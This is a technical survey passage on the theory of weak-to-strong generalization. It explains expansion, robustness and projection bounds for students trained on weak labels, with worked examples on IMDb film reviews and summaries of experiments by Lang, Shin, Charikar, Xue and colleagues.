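Few real models give every paraphrase of every text the same label, so Lang and colleagues extend the theorem to students that are consistent on average. If a random neighbour of a random input gets a different label from the input with probability at most $\gamma$, then at most a fraction $\gamma/\eta$ of inputs are not $\eta$-robust. With $\gamma=0.02$ and $\eta=0.1$, at most 20% of inputs can have more than a tenth of their neighbours labelled differently.

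The tolerance $\eta$ has to be smaller than the local share of wrong labels. In case A, a student that copied every label would still give each correctly labelled input the same label as 80 of the 100 inputs around it. It would therefore be $0.2$-robust at every correctly labelled input while repeating every mistake.

The extended theorem deals with this by requiring that the neighbourhoods stay large no matter which links are removed, up to a share $\eta$ of the total weight. In case A, $\eta=0.1$ is enough to cut off half of the wrongly labelled inputs in each group, which lowers $c$ from 1 to 0.5. At $\eta=0.2$, all of them can be cut off and $c$ falls to zero.

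### Measuring expansion on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on IMDb film reviews. Their supervisor was the rule based on "incredible" and "horrible", which labelled about 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of the pretrained sentence model SentenceBERT. They trained it five times, each on a different random 80% of the labelled reviews, and used no true labels to decide when to stop.

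Two reviews counted as neighbours if a paraphrasing model could turn one into the other. Such pairs rarely occur in a sample of real reviews, so the team generated them. The rule labelled one negative review positive because it called watching the film "an incredible burden". A paraphrasing model rewrote the review without "incredible", and GPT-4 then added "horrible", which produced a neighbour that the rule labels correctly. A classifier trained on true labels filtered out paraphrases that seemed to change the sentiment.

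With one such neighbour $n(x)$ for each wrongly labelled review $x$, the expansion of a set $U$ can be estimated by comparing two shares:

$$\hat c(U)=\frac{\text{share of wrongly labelled reviews whose neighbour } n(x)\text{ is in } U}{\text{share of correctly labelled reviews in } U}$$

The theorem requires the smallest value over all the sets that any student could produce. An exact search is impractical, so the team computed $\hat c$ for the sets their trained students produced and took the lowest value.

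| Reviews | Weak error | Expansion $c$ | Disagreement with labels | Tighter bound | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.848 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.497 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

For the negative reviews, the bound was below the rule's error rate, and the student corrected most of the rule's mistakes. For the positive reviews, the bound was above the rule's error rate, so it did not guarantee any improvement. The student's error on these reviews was 35% in the worst of five runs and 30.9% on average, against 32.9% for the rule. The standard deviation across runs was 4.6 points, so it is unclear whether the student improved on the rule.

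The net change for the positive reviews also combines many corrections with many new errors. Because there are only two possible labels, the three error rates determine $\kappa$ through the counting identity. If they all came from the same run, the student corrected the labels of about 13.5% of the covered positive reviews, made new errors on about 15.5% and inherited errors on about 19.5%. This resembles case C, where corrections and new errors cancel out. For the negative reviews, the same calculation gives about 9.5% corrected, 2.5% new errors and 1.5% inherited errors.

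### Where the surviving errors are

The theorem only gives an upper bound on a student's average error over a class, so it doesn't prove that any errors remain. In case B, where expansion is low, a student that labelled the first group correctly would be just as robust as one that copied the wrong labels. The correct student would disagree with 20% of the labels, which raises its bound to 0.40, even though it would make no errors.

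Case B singles out the copying student only once training is taken into account. It fits every label, whereas the accurate student fails on 100 of them. The same reasoning gives a lower limit for any region $G$ of covered inputs. Wherever the label is wrong and the student matches it, the student is wrong too, so

$$\mathbb P(f=\tilde y\neq y\mid G)\ge\alpha_G-\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid G)$$

where $\alpha_G$ is the share of wrong labels in $G$. In the first group of case B this is $1-0=1$, so every error survives. In the first group of case C it is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. A student that gives the whole group one label goes further and inherits all 80 errors. Surviving errors are thus certain wherever most labels are wrong and the student still fits most of them.

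Lang and colleagues allow a class to be split into smaller parts, so the theorem can be used to locate corrections. In each of the last four groups of case C, 5% of the labels are wrong, $c$ is 1, and the student disagrees with 5% of the labels. The tighter bound is then zero, so the theorem guarantees that the student corrects every error there. But it doesn't apply to the first group, where 80% of the labels are wrong, because it requires $\alpha<\tfrac12$ in each part.

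An older condition, from Wei and colleagues, comes closer to identifying such regions in real data. It requires expansion from wrongly labelled inputs to correctly labelled neighbours, the reverse of the direction in the correction theorem. In Lang and colleagues' notation, this expansion must exceed $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which means that every sizeable set of wrongly labelled inputs must have correctly labelled neighbours that outweigh it.

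Lang and colleagues also measured this reverse expansion. It was 0.17 for the negative reviews, above the required 0.12, but 0.32 for the positive reviews, well below the required 0.49. A value of 0.32 means that the correctly labelled neighbours of some set of mislabelled positive reviews have only about two thirds of that set's weight. Such a set is a good candidate for a dense error region, although the method generates only one neighbour per review and so may miss other neighbours.

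### Can anyone choose the neighbourhoods to fit the result?

The definitions allow any symmetric measure of similarity. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), who build on the theorem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, call their own version of the bound "highly dependent on the neighborhood function". This freedom opens the theorem to a charge of circularity. Suppose someone trains a student first and then defines two inputs of the same class as neighbours whenever the student gives them the same label. The student is then perfectly robust by definition, and the value of $c$ for its own set $V$ is the share of wrong labels it corrected divided by the share of correct labels it kept. The theorem would still be true, but it would only restate the student's results.

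Fixing the neighbourhoods before training avoids this problem. Larger neighbourhoods then make expansion easier to satisfy and robustness harder. If the whole class counted as one neighbourhood in case B, $c$ would rise from 0 to 1, but a student that copied the first group's wrong labels would be inconsistent at every input, so the theorem would no longer apply to it.

Lang and colleagues can also reply that their definition, paraphrase, has nothing to do with the student's answers, and that expansion is measurable. They prove that an estimate from a finite sample is unlikely to exceed the true value by much more than

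$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal M)}{n_A}}$$

where $n_A$ is the number of wrongly labelled examples and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal M)$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how varied the candidate sets are. In principle, then, someone could check expansion before relying on a student.

In the film-review experiment, this guarantee is too weak to help. A linear classifier on SentenceBERT's 768 features has a dimension of 769, and each class had only one or two hundred wrongly labelled reviews in the sample. The square root alone is therefore about 2 or more, while $c$ is at most 1. The search for the worst set also tried only the sets from five training runs, and another student might produce a set that expands much less. The measurement required true labels and students already trained on the weak labels, so it was more useful for checking the theory than for predicting results.

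A more serious gap is that Lang and colleagues left robustness out when they calculated the bounds for the reviews. For example, the word-counting student matches every weak label, so it is right about every correctly labelled review, including all the rewritten ones. Ignoring robustness gives it an expansion of 1 and a simple bound of $-\alpha/2$, a negative error rate, even though it repeats all the rule's mistakes. The theorem doesn't apply to this student because its answer changes whenever a paraphrase replaces "incredible" with "horrible". The SentenceBERT student presumably changes its answers less often, but the reported bounds assume that it does. Under the tighter formula, the bound for the negative reviews would stay below the rule's error rate only if the student were fully consistent on at least roughly three quarters of them.

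Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, did include robustness when they measured the bound on a very different task, outlining cell nuclei in images of rat brains. The supervisor was Segment Anything, a general image model that handles overlapping nuclei poorly. The student learned from cleaned-up versions of the supervisor's outlines and from artificial overlaps made by pasting nuclei on top of each other. The supervisor was wrong on 19% of nuclei and the student on 16%. With $c=0.43$, 15% of inputs non-robust and a disagreement of 17%, the bound was 32%.

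Bai and colleagues regard this as good agreement, but a limit of 0.32 would hold even if the student were much worse than its supervisor. The trivial limit, disagreement plus weak error, is 0.36, and even the tighter formula gives about 0.25. So the student corrected errors in a case where the theorem did not guarantee correction. The student also had eight image channels and the supervisor only two, so some of the gain may have come from the extra information.

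Shin and colleagues looked for a property of the data that they could estimate without true labels and change before training. They suppose that some inputs contain only an easy pattern, which both models can use, some contain only a hard pattern, which only the student can use, and some contain both. The supervisor labels the inputs with both patterns fairly accurately by relying on the easy one. The student can learn the hard pattern from those inputs and then correct the supervisor's labels on inputs that contain only the hard pattern. In their version of the theorem, the inputs with both patterns are the correctly labelled neighbours from which corrections spread.

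To find these inputs, they first set aside the ones on which the supervisor had low confidence, which probably contained only the hard pattern. From the rest, they picked those whose features most resembled that group. They then trained students on sets with different proportions of these overlapping inputs. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student eight billion, and they used 19 datasets. The students' accuracy generally rose with the proportion of overlap. In a simulation where they controlled both patterns, accuracy improved mainly on inputs with only the hard pattern, as the theory predicts.

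The researchers chose the training data by a rule fixed in advance, so the neighbour account does more than redescribe their results. The language-model experiments have another possible explanation, though. The inputs without overlap include those the supervisor was least sure about, so data with a higher proportion of overlap probably also had fewer wrong labels. That alone might have improved the students, even if no correction spread from one input to another.

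## What the student does where the supervisor gave no label

A weak supervisor often labels only a small part of the data, and what the student does with the rest depends on how far those labels spread. In the film-review experiment, the rule left about 94% of the reviews unlabelled. Lang and colleagues' SentenceBERT student correctly classified 85.8% of the unlabelled negative reviews and 74.9% of the unlabelled positive ones. Its accuracy over all reviews was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels. The word-counting student classified every unlabelled review as negative and scored 50.1%.

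Lang and colleagues use the term "coverage expansion" for a student's success on inputs its supervisor did not label. Earlier theory explains little of this. They show that one earlier bound for rule-labelled data counts every unlabelled input as an error, which is worse than guessing. Wei and colleagues' theorem, adapted to this setting, applies only if the supervisor labels at least two thirds of the inputs.

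### How a label spreads

Suppose an uncovered review $x$ is a paraphrase of a covered review $x'$ and has the same true label. A student that is robust at $x$ gives both reviews the same answer. If that answer also matches the weak label of $x'$, then $f(x)=\tilde y(x')$, so the label has in effect spread from $x'$ to $x$. The student is then right about $x$ exactly when that label is correct. If $x$ has both correctly and wrongly labelled neighbours, a robust student has to disagree with some of their labels.

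This gives a limit on the student's errors. Consider one class and a fully robust student, and let $u$ be the share of uncovered inputs that the student gets wrong. It must also be wrong on every correctly labelled neighbour of those inputs, and so disagree with the supervisor there. On the remaining share, $1-u$, it is right, so it must be right on their wrongly labelled neighbours too, which again means disagreeing. If both sets of neighbours are large enough, with the same expansion factor $c$, then

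$$\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid S)\ \ge\ c(1-\alpha)\,u+c\,\alpha\,(1-u)$$

Solving for $u$ gives the main term of Lang and colleagues' theorem. The full statement allows for inconsistency and exempts sets smaller than a share $q$ of the uncovered inputs. It requires $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid S)+\mathbb P(\bar R\mid T)<c(1-q-\alpha)$, and concludes that

$$\mathrm{err}(f,y\mid T)\le\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\Big)\mathbb P(\bar R\mid T)+\max\Big(q,\ \frac{\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid S)-c\,\alpha}{c\,(1-2\alpha)}\Big)$$

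The accuracy guarantee needs wrongly labelled neighbours because a student can disagree with the weak labels by correcting them or by making new errors, and only the new errors are a bad sign. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong, $c=1$, and a robust student disagrees with a fifth of all the labels. The bound that uses both correctly and wrongly labelled neighbours is zero, because correcting the wrong labels accounts for all the disagreement. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that uses only correctly labelled neighbours, in which the last fraction becomes $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid S)/(c(1-\alpha))$. For the same student, that version allows an error of 25%, since all of the disagreement might come from new errors.

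### The uncovered film reviews

For the film reviews, the team used a version of the theorem with a separate expansion factor for each kind of neighbour. The errors in the table are the worst of five training runs.

| Uncovered reviews | Expansion to correct labels | Expansion to wrong labels | Bound | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Positive | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

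Both bounds are below the 50% error of random guessing, which Lang and colleagues consider the right comparison because there is no weak label to improve on. With the same measurements, the version of the bound that ignores wrongly labelled neighbours gives about 84% for the negative reviews and 58% for the positive ones, so it doesn't guarantee that the student does better than random guessing.

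The calculation leaves out robustness, as it did for the covered reviews. This matters most for the negative reviews, where expansion to correct labels is so low that the theorem's condition barely holds. By the reported figures, the theorem would stop applying if the student were inconsistent on more than 2% or 3% of the uncovered negative reviews. The limit is higher for the positive reviews, but inconsistency on about a tenth of them would raise the error bound to the level of guessing.

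### Wrong labels spread too

We can add ten inputs without supervisor labels to each group of the five-group example, and let the student again give each group its most common label. In case A, the correct label is the most common in every group, so the student gets all 50 new inputs right. In case B, the first group contains only wrong labels, so the student gets that group's ten new inputs wrong. The same happens in case C, where the first group has 80 wrong labels and 20 correct ones.

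In cases B and C, then, the student is wrong on 20% of the uncovered inputs. The version of the theorem that uses only correctly labelled neighbours gives exactly this figure as its bound when $q=0.2$, which is just large enough to exempt the first group, whose unlabelled inputs have few or no correctly labelled neighbours. The bound limits the number of errors, and we can tell from the neighbourhoods where they can occur.

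Such errors are harder to catch than those on covered inputs. In case C, a person who compared the student's answers with the supervisor's would notice that they disagree on 20 inputs in the first group, but couldn't make that comparison on the ten unlabelled inputs because the supervisor gave no answers for them.

The film-review measurements contain some evidence that real errors follow this pattern. The covered reviews that Lang and colleagues had rewritten without either of the rule's words count as uncovered. The expansion factor of 0.16 means that the student was only about a sixth as likely to misjudge a rewritten version of a correctly labelled negative review as an ordinary uncovered negative review. The factor of 0.55 means that it was only about half as likely to be right about a rewritten version of a mislabelled positive review as about an ordinary uncovered positive one. Multiplying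 these factors by the student's average error and accuracy gives rough error rates for each kind of review:

| | All uncovered reviews | Rewritten from correctly labelled reviews | Rewritten from mislabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 14% | 2% | 16% |
| Positive | 25% | 19% | 59% |

In both classes, errors are much more common next to wrong labels. All the rewritten reviews had passed the classifier trained on true labels, so they were not simply unreadable. The real contrast is probably smaller, because the factors are the lowest from five runs while the accuracies are averages. A positive review that uses the word "horrible" may also be harder to judge than most, even with that word removed.

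### Learning a hard pattern from inputs that also contain an easy one

Paraphrases are very close neighbours, but a label can spread to much less similar inputs if any two inputs that share a pattern the student can use count as neighbours. Shin and colleagues use this idea to explain how the student succeeds on inputs that the supervisor doesn't understand. Their model splits each input into two parts, $x=[x_{\text{easy}},x_{\text{hard}}]$, and the supervisor can use only $x_{\text{easy}}$. Inputs that contain both an easy and a hard pattern are called overlap inputs, and their share of all inputs is the overlap density.

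The supervisor's error rate is $\varepsilon_1$ on inputs with the easy pattern and a much higher $\varepsilon_2$ on inputs with only the hard pattern. The student can therefore learn little about the hard pattern from the hard-only inputs, so how quickly it learns that pattern depends on the number of inputs with both patterns, however large the training set is.

Their main theorem covers a supervisor that labels everything. Let $H$ be the hard-only inputs of one class and $O^{\text{good}}$ the correctly labelled overlap inputs of that class. Suppose that $O^{\text{good}}$ expands to the wrongly labelled part of $H$ with factor $c$. Then

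$$\mathrm{err}(f,y\mid H)\le\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid H)+\varepsilon_2-2c\,\varepsilon_2\Big(1-\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid O^{\text{good}})-\mathbb P(\bar R\mid O^{\text{good}})\Big)$$

This is the correction theorem's counting argument, restricted to hard inputs. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on half of $H$ and $c=0.6$. A robust student that matches every label in $O^{\text{good}}$ must correct at least 60% of the wrong labels in $H$. If it corrects exactly that many and makes no new errors, it disagrees with 30% of the labels in $H$. The bound is then $0.3+0.5-0.6=0.2$, which equals the student's actual error on $H$.

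For a supervisor that abstains on some hard-only inputs, Shin and colleagues prove a second bound. With $O$ for all covered overlap inputs of the class and $H_T$ for the uncovered hard-only ones,

$$\mathrm{err}(f,y\mid H_T)\le\mathbb P(\bar R\mid H_T)+\max\Big(q,\ \frac{\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y\mid O)}{c\,(1-\varepsilon_1)}\Big)$$

Suppose 10% of the overlap labels are wrong, a robust student disagrees with 10% of the overlap labels, and $c=0.8$. The student's error on the uncovered hard inputs is then at most about 14%, provided $q$ is no larger than that. This bound holds even if the supervisor has no information about those inputs.

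The main theorem assumes that the supervisor is wrong on at most half of the hard-only inputs in each class. This assumption fails in the simplest form of the model, where $x_{\text{easy}}$ is zero for every hard-only input, so a supervisor that sees only $x_{\text{easy}}$ gives all of them the same label. That label is right for all the hard-only inputs in one class and wrong for all those in the other, and the wrongly labeled inputs form a dense error region. Noise in the input prevents this. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), which studies a similar division into easy and hard signals, the weak model's output on a hard-only input depends only on noise, so it is wrong exactly half the time. A real supervisor might guess at random on inputs it can't classify, which leaves no rule in its errors for the student to copy, or it might habitually give a default answer, which the student could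 learn very easily.

### Finding overlap inputs

To find overlap inputs, Shin and colleagues use the supervisor's confidence and each input's similarity to the low-confidence inputs, which they treat as hard-only. An input's similarity score is its similarity to the closest hard-only input, which for language models they measure by the angle between last-layer vectors. They sort each set of scores and put the cut-off where the scores change sharply.

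The method found very different amounts of overlap across the 19 language datasets. It classed about 3,850 of 5,000 Amazon product reviews as overlap and 407 as hard-only. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs built to make paraphrases hard to recognize, it classed 663 of 5,000 inputs as overlap and 2,529 as hard-only.

For each dataset, the students' training sets were the same size, but the share of overlap inputs varied from 0% to 100%. At 100%, the training set contained no inputs that the method had classed as hard-only, so any success on those inputs is coverage expansion. Shin and colleagues report that with little overlap, the student can do worse than its supervisor. With a moderate amount, it roughly matches the supervisor or does slightly better, and with a lot, it approaches the performance of a student trained on true labels. They saw similar trends on nine datasets labelled by combinations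 of simple rules, with a small neural network as the student.

These outcomes test the theory only weakly, because "little overlap" also includes cases where the detection method is too unreliable. Any dataset on which the student fails to improve can therefore go into that category. Low confidence is also an imperfect sign of a hard-only input, since the supervisor may be unsure because the easy pattern is faint. One test gives the idea some support. A neural network picked the overlap inputs, and a very different kind of student, an ensemble of decision trees, trained on them. Accuracy again tended to rise with overlap, so the method may be finding something in the data that doesn't depend on one model's features.

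### Which hard inputs stay wrong

The simulation's results are clearer because Shin and colleagues knew which patterns each input contained. They gave each pattern 20 features and hid the hard features from the supervisor, so its accuracy on hard-only inputs was no better than chance. They trained the student only on overlap inputs, adding five at a time. The student improved on hard-only inputs, but on easy-only inputs it started out less accurate than the supervisor and caught up without surpassing it.

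Adding easy-only inputs instead of overlap inputs did not improve accuracy on hard-only inputs, since easy-only inputs carry no information about the hard pattern. Adding hard-only inputs did not help either, because their labels were mostly noise. A few easy-only inputs mistaken for overlap inputs made little difference, but when they made up 30% or more of the supposed overlap data, the student relied too heavily on the easy pattern. Hard-only inputs mistaken for overlap inputs sharply reduced the benefit of the overlap data.

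When overlap is scarce, the remaining errors should be on inputs whose hard pattern rarely or never appears together with something the supervisor recognizes. Suppose some film reviewers complain about boredom by saying how often they checked their watches, and others by praising the cinema's seats. If the first complaint often appears in reviews that also say "horrible", the student can learn it and apply it to reviews without that word. If the second never appears with either of the rule's words, the student has no label to learn it from. A person might find both complaints equally obvious, so difficulty alone doesn't determine which errors remain. A single overlap density for a whole dataset can hide this gap, because one common hard pattern may account for nearly all the overlap.

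The student's errors would then cluster on inputs that the supervisor can't label reliably, simply because the student has useful labels for one pattern but not for another.

### Inputs with no labelled neighbours

If a set of uncovered inputs has no labelled neighbours, its expansion factor is zero. The theorem can then apply only if $q$ is large enough to exempt the set, and it gives no guarantee for the exempted inputs. Consistency doesn't help, because a student that is perfectly robust on such a set can still get all of it right or all of it wrong. The student's accuracy there depends on how its features extend from labelled inputs to distant ones, and on details of training that the theorem leaves out. The word-counting student, whose default answer decided every uncovered review, is an extreme example.

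This complicates the common advice to discard doubtful labels, since each discarded label leaves another input uncovered. If someone discarded the first group's 100 labels in case B, the student would no longer necessarily get that group wrong. But the group would then have no labels, and the theorem would have to exempt its 110 inputs, 73% of the uncovered total of 150. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) treats label quality and question quality as separate problems. Its method addresses them in two stages, and the second stage raised the PGR above the level reached in the first.

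Some evidence on how pretrained models behave far from their training data comes from *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which trained models on questions of one difficulty level and tested them on others. Training on easy questions gave limited help with hard ones, and vice versa, and the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. The pattern was similar across model families and sizes, so a larger student may not be enough to overcome this limit. However, difficulty is only a rough measure of distance from the training data, because a hard question can have an easy paraphrase, and two equally difficult questions can have nothing else in common.

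## Why the student copies only errors its features can express

Another group of theories starts from the student's features instead of from neighbouring inputs. They treat the supervisor's error as a pattern over all inputs. The student keeps the part it can build from its own features and loses the rest.

### Fitting weak labels as a projection

In the simplest version, the student is a pretrained model, and training changes only a linear layer on top of its fixed representation. Its output is a weighted sum of features, and $V$ is the set of all such sums. Suppose labels are numbers, training minimizes squared error, and the supply of weak labels is unlimited. The size of a function $h$ is its mean square, $\|h\|^2=\mathbb E[h(x)^2]$, and two functions are orthogonal if their product averages zero. Training produces the function in $V$ closest to the weak labels $\tilde y$. This is the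 orthogonal projection $f=P\tilde y$, which keeps the part of $\tilde y$ that lies in $V$ and drops the part orthogonal to every feature.

Let $e=\tilde y-y$ be the supervisor's error, and suppose for now that the student can express the truth, so that $Py=y$. Then

$$f=P(y+e)=y+Pe$$

The student's error is $Pe$, the part of the supervisor's error that lies in $V$. The two parts of $e$ are orthogonal, so their mean squares add up as in Pythagoras' theorem:

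$$\|e\|^2=\underbrace{\|Pe\|^2}_{\text{inherited}}+\underbrace{\|(I-P)e\|^2}_{\text{removed}}$$

The removed part is also the whole difference between supervisor and student, since $\tilde y-f=e-Pe$. Therefore

$$\|\tilde y-y\|^2-\|f-y\|^2=\|\tilde y-f\|^2$$

and the student's gain equals its disagreement with the supervisor.

Take film reviews that receive a numerical score. Let $s$ be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a long review and −1 for a short one, with all four combinations equally common. The true score is $2s$. The supervisor gives $1.5s+\ell$, so it understates the sentiment and adds a point for length. Its error is $-0.5s+\ell$, with a mean square of $0.25+1=1.25$. The outcome for the student depends on its features:

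| Student's features | Score it learns | Student error | Gain | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $1.5s$ | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| $s$ and $\ell$ | $1.5s+\ell$ | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| $\ell$ | $\ell$ | 5 | −3.75 | 2.25 |

A student that detects only sentiment drops the bonus for length but keeps the understatement, because it can express a score of $1.5s$ as easily as $2s$. Adding a feature for length makes the student more expressive but five times worse, since it can now copy the supervisor completely, even though it still has no model of the supervisor.

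The student in the last row cannot express the truth. If $a=\|(I-P)y\|^2$ is the error it would have with true labels, then

$$\|f-y\|^2=a+\|Pe\|^2,\qquad \text{gain}=\|(I-P)e\|^2-a$$

Here $a=4$, and the student removes only 0.25 of the supervisor's error, so it ends up 3.75 worse.

A lower squared error does not always mean higher accuracy. If every score above zero counts as positive, the supervisor already classifies all the reviews correctly, so the first student's lower error changes no classifications. The projection account also describes surviving errors as patterns, such as "too high for long texts", and identifying the regions of inputs where these patterns cause wrong answers takes a further step.

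### How far the gain matches the disagreement

A more general form of the result comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It requires only that the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also available. If the set contains the truth and the student is the function in it that best fits the weak labels, then

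$$\|f-y\|^2\le\|\tilde y-y\|^2-\|\tilde y-f\|^2$$

so the gain is at least as large as the disagreement. The proof starts by expanding the supervisor's error:

$$\|\tilde y-y\|^2=\|\tilde y-f\|^2+\|f-y\|^2+2\,\mathbb E\big[(\tilde y-f)(f-y)\big]$$

If the student moves a tiny step from $f$ towards the truth, convexity keeps it inside the set. The step cannot bring the student closer to the weak labels, because $f$ was already the closest function to them in the set, so the last term must be zero or positive. Dropping that term gives the inequality.

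Charikar and colleagues also allow for a student that can only get within $\varepsilon$ of the truth and is trained on only $n$ weak labels. The guarantee then weakens by two terms, one of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and one of order $n^{-1/4}$. Making the second term ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels, so the bound is loose for data sets of ordinary size.

In their experiments the match was much closer than that. They built artificial regression tasks from a random five-layer network, gave the supervisor a two-layer representation and the student an eight-layer one, and found gains almost exactly equal to the disagreement. They then predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility, using MolBERT, a model pretrained on molecules, as the student and eight much smaller networks as supervisors. On one of the three datasets, they ranked the students by the supervisor's error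 minus the disagreement, which the theorem gives as an approximate upper limit on the student's error. The student with the lowest limit was the best. However, every student's average error exceeded its limit by 0.04 to 0.17, on errors of 1.07 to 1.24, so the gain fell somewhat short of the disagreement. The ranking also requires some true labels to measure the supervisor's error.

A student's disagreement with its supervisor means a gain in accuracy only if the student can express the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles and had the model with the better representation supervise the one with the worse representation, the disagreement matched the student's loss of accuracy. When both models had little pretraining data, the simpler network learned the better representation, so the roles also reversed. They conclude that the quality of a model's representation, not its expressive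 power, should decide which model counts as strong.

This also explains an apparent conflict with the expansion bounds, which get weaker as the student disagrees with more of the labels. Under the expansion assumptions, some of those disagreements may be new errors. The projection argument assumes that the student can represent the truth and that training finds the best fit. Together, these assumptions guarantee that the disagreement is supervisor error that the student has removed.

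### Beyond squared error

Most classifiers output probabilities and train on a different loss, cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to all Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent, and both squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probabilities are examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) works with the same family of losses. If $\mathrm{XE}$ is the average cross-entropy, the result for two classes is

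$$\mathrm{XE}(y\,\|\,f)\le\mathrm{XE}(y\,\|\,\tilde y)-\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,\tilde y)$$

There are two obstacles to applying it. The proof assumes a student that minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,\tilde y)$, whereas ordinary training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde y\,\|\,f)$, which is a different quantity because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. It also assumes a convex set of classifiers, but the average of two logistic classifiers is usually not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address the lack of convexity by training a weighted mixture of $k$ logistic layers, which adds an error that vanishes as $k$ grows. In their tests, about 100 layers were enough for the gain to follow the disagreement closely.

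Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker result for ordinary training in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They show that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between student and supervisor. A student that imitates its supervisor closely therefore cannot be much better or worse than the supervisor. The bound is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show that disagreement helps.

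Regularization changes the identity too. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, shrinks the student's output as well as restricting it to $V$. Li and Cai give an extreme example in which the student halves every label. If the truth is 1, the student answers correctly when the supervisor's label is 2, but answers 0.5 when trained on the true label. The true-label "ceiling" in the PGR is therefore not always the best possible result. The projection is a better approximation with the mild shrinkage that is usual in practice.

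### What the supervisor misses and the student can learn

The identity takes the supervisor's error as given. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive that error from the supervisor's features and let both models learn from limited samples. In their setting, the supervisor fits true labels on one set of inputs, then labels $n$ fresh inputs for the student. Both models use ridge regression on fixed representations.

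They split each representation into two parts. The principal part contains the directions whose statistics in the sample closely match those in the whole population. The remaining directions can help a model fit its training labels but contribute almost nothing on new inputs. Let $K_w$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of inner products between the supervisor's principal representations of the student's training inputs, divided by $n$, and let $K_s$ be the same matrix for the student. They define

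$$P_w=K_w\big(K_w+(\beta_w+\gamma_w)I\big)^{-1},\qquad P_s=K_s\big(K_s+(\beta_s+\gamma_s)I\big)^{-1}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the ridge penalty and $\gamma$ is the extra shrinkage that the non-principal directions cause. The matrices act as soft projections. The student's matrix multiplies a direction in which $K_s$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta_s+\gamma_s)$. If $\beta_s+\gamma_s=0.1$, the student keeps 91% of a direction with $\lambda=1$ but only 9% of a direction with $\lambda=0.01$.

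The main theorem concerns the student's shortfall, which is the mean squared difference on new inputs between the student trained on weak labels and the same model trained on true ones. With $\mathbf y$ for the vector of the $n$ true labels, the shortfall is

$$\Big\|P_s(I-P_w)\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\mathbf y\Big\|^2$$

up to a term that vanishes as the samples grow. Reading from right to left, $P_w\mathbf y$ is what the supervisor can learn about the truth, so $(I-P_w)\mathbf y$ is what it gets wrong, and $P_s$ picks out the portion of those mistakes that the student can express. If the student would be nearly perfect with true labels, the shortfall is almost the same as its error. Otherwise, the square root of its error is at most the square root of the shortfall plus the square root of the ceiling's error.

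The formula has the same form as $\|Pe\|^2$ but covers fewer supervisors, because it assumes that all of a supervisor's errors come from fitting true labels with inadequate features. Hand-written rules, like the one based on "incredible", and annotators with a fixed prejudice don't learn this way, so the projection identity applies to their labels but the expression with $P_w$ does not.

### How a student can fit wrong labels and still correct them

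Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a case in which the student fits the weak labels almost perfectly. The truth $y$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The supervisor's only useful feature mixes the truth with independent noise $\zeta$ of the same size:

$$q=\sqrt{\eta}\,y+\sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta$$

The student has a feature equal to $y$. Each model also has a very large number of features that contain only small random noise.

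Let $\eta=0.6$. The best prediction of $y$ from $q$ is $\sqrt{0.6}\,q$, so the weak labels and their errors are approximately

$$\tilde y=0.6\,y+0.49\,\zeta,\qquad e=-0.4\,y+0.49\,\zeta$$

The supervisor's mean squared error is $0.16+0.24=0.40$. On new inputs the student can express the term in $y$ but not the term in $\zeta$, so it predicts $0.6\,y$ and has an error of 0.16. The gain of 0.24 equals the student's disagreement with the supervisor on those inputs.

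On the training inputs, however, the student matches $0.6\,y+0.49\,\zeta$ almost exactly. The noise features distinguish each training input from the others, so the student can use them to add the right value of $0.49\,\zeta$ for that input alone. A new input's noise features are nearly orthogonal to those of all the training inputs, so these memorized corrections hardly affect it. With $n$ training inputs and $d$ features, they add an error of about $0.24\,n/d$, which is about 0.00002 for 1,000 inputs and ten million features.

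The student could also memorize the term in $y$, but it learns that term as a rule because the rule needs much smaller weights. Using the feature $y$ with weight 0.6 adds $0.6^2=0.36$ to the sum of squared weights, however many inputs there are. Memorizing the same values through fingerprints adds about $0.36\,n/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the noise features, which the example assumes is much smaller than $n$.

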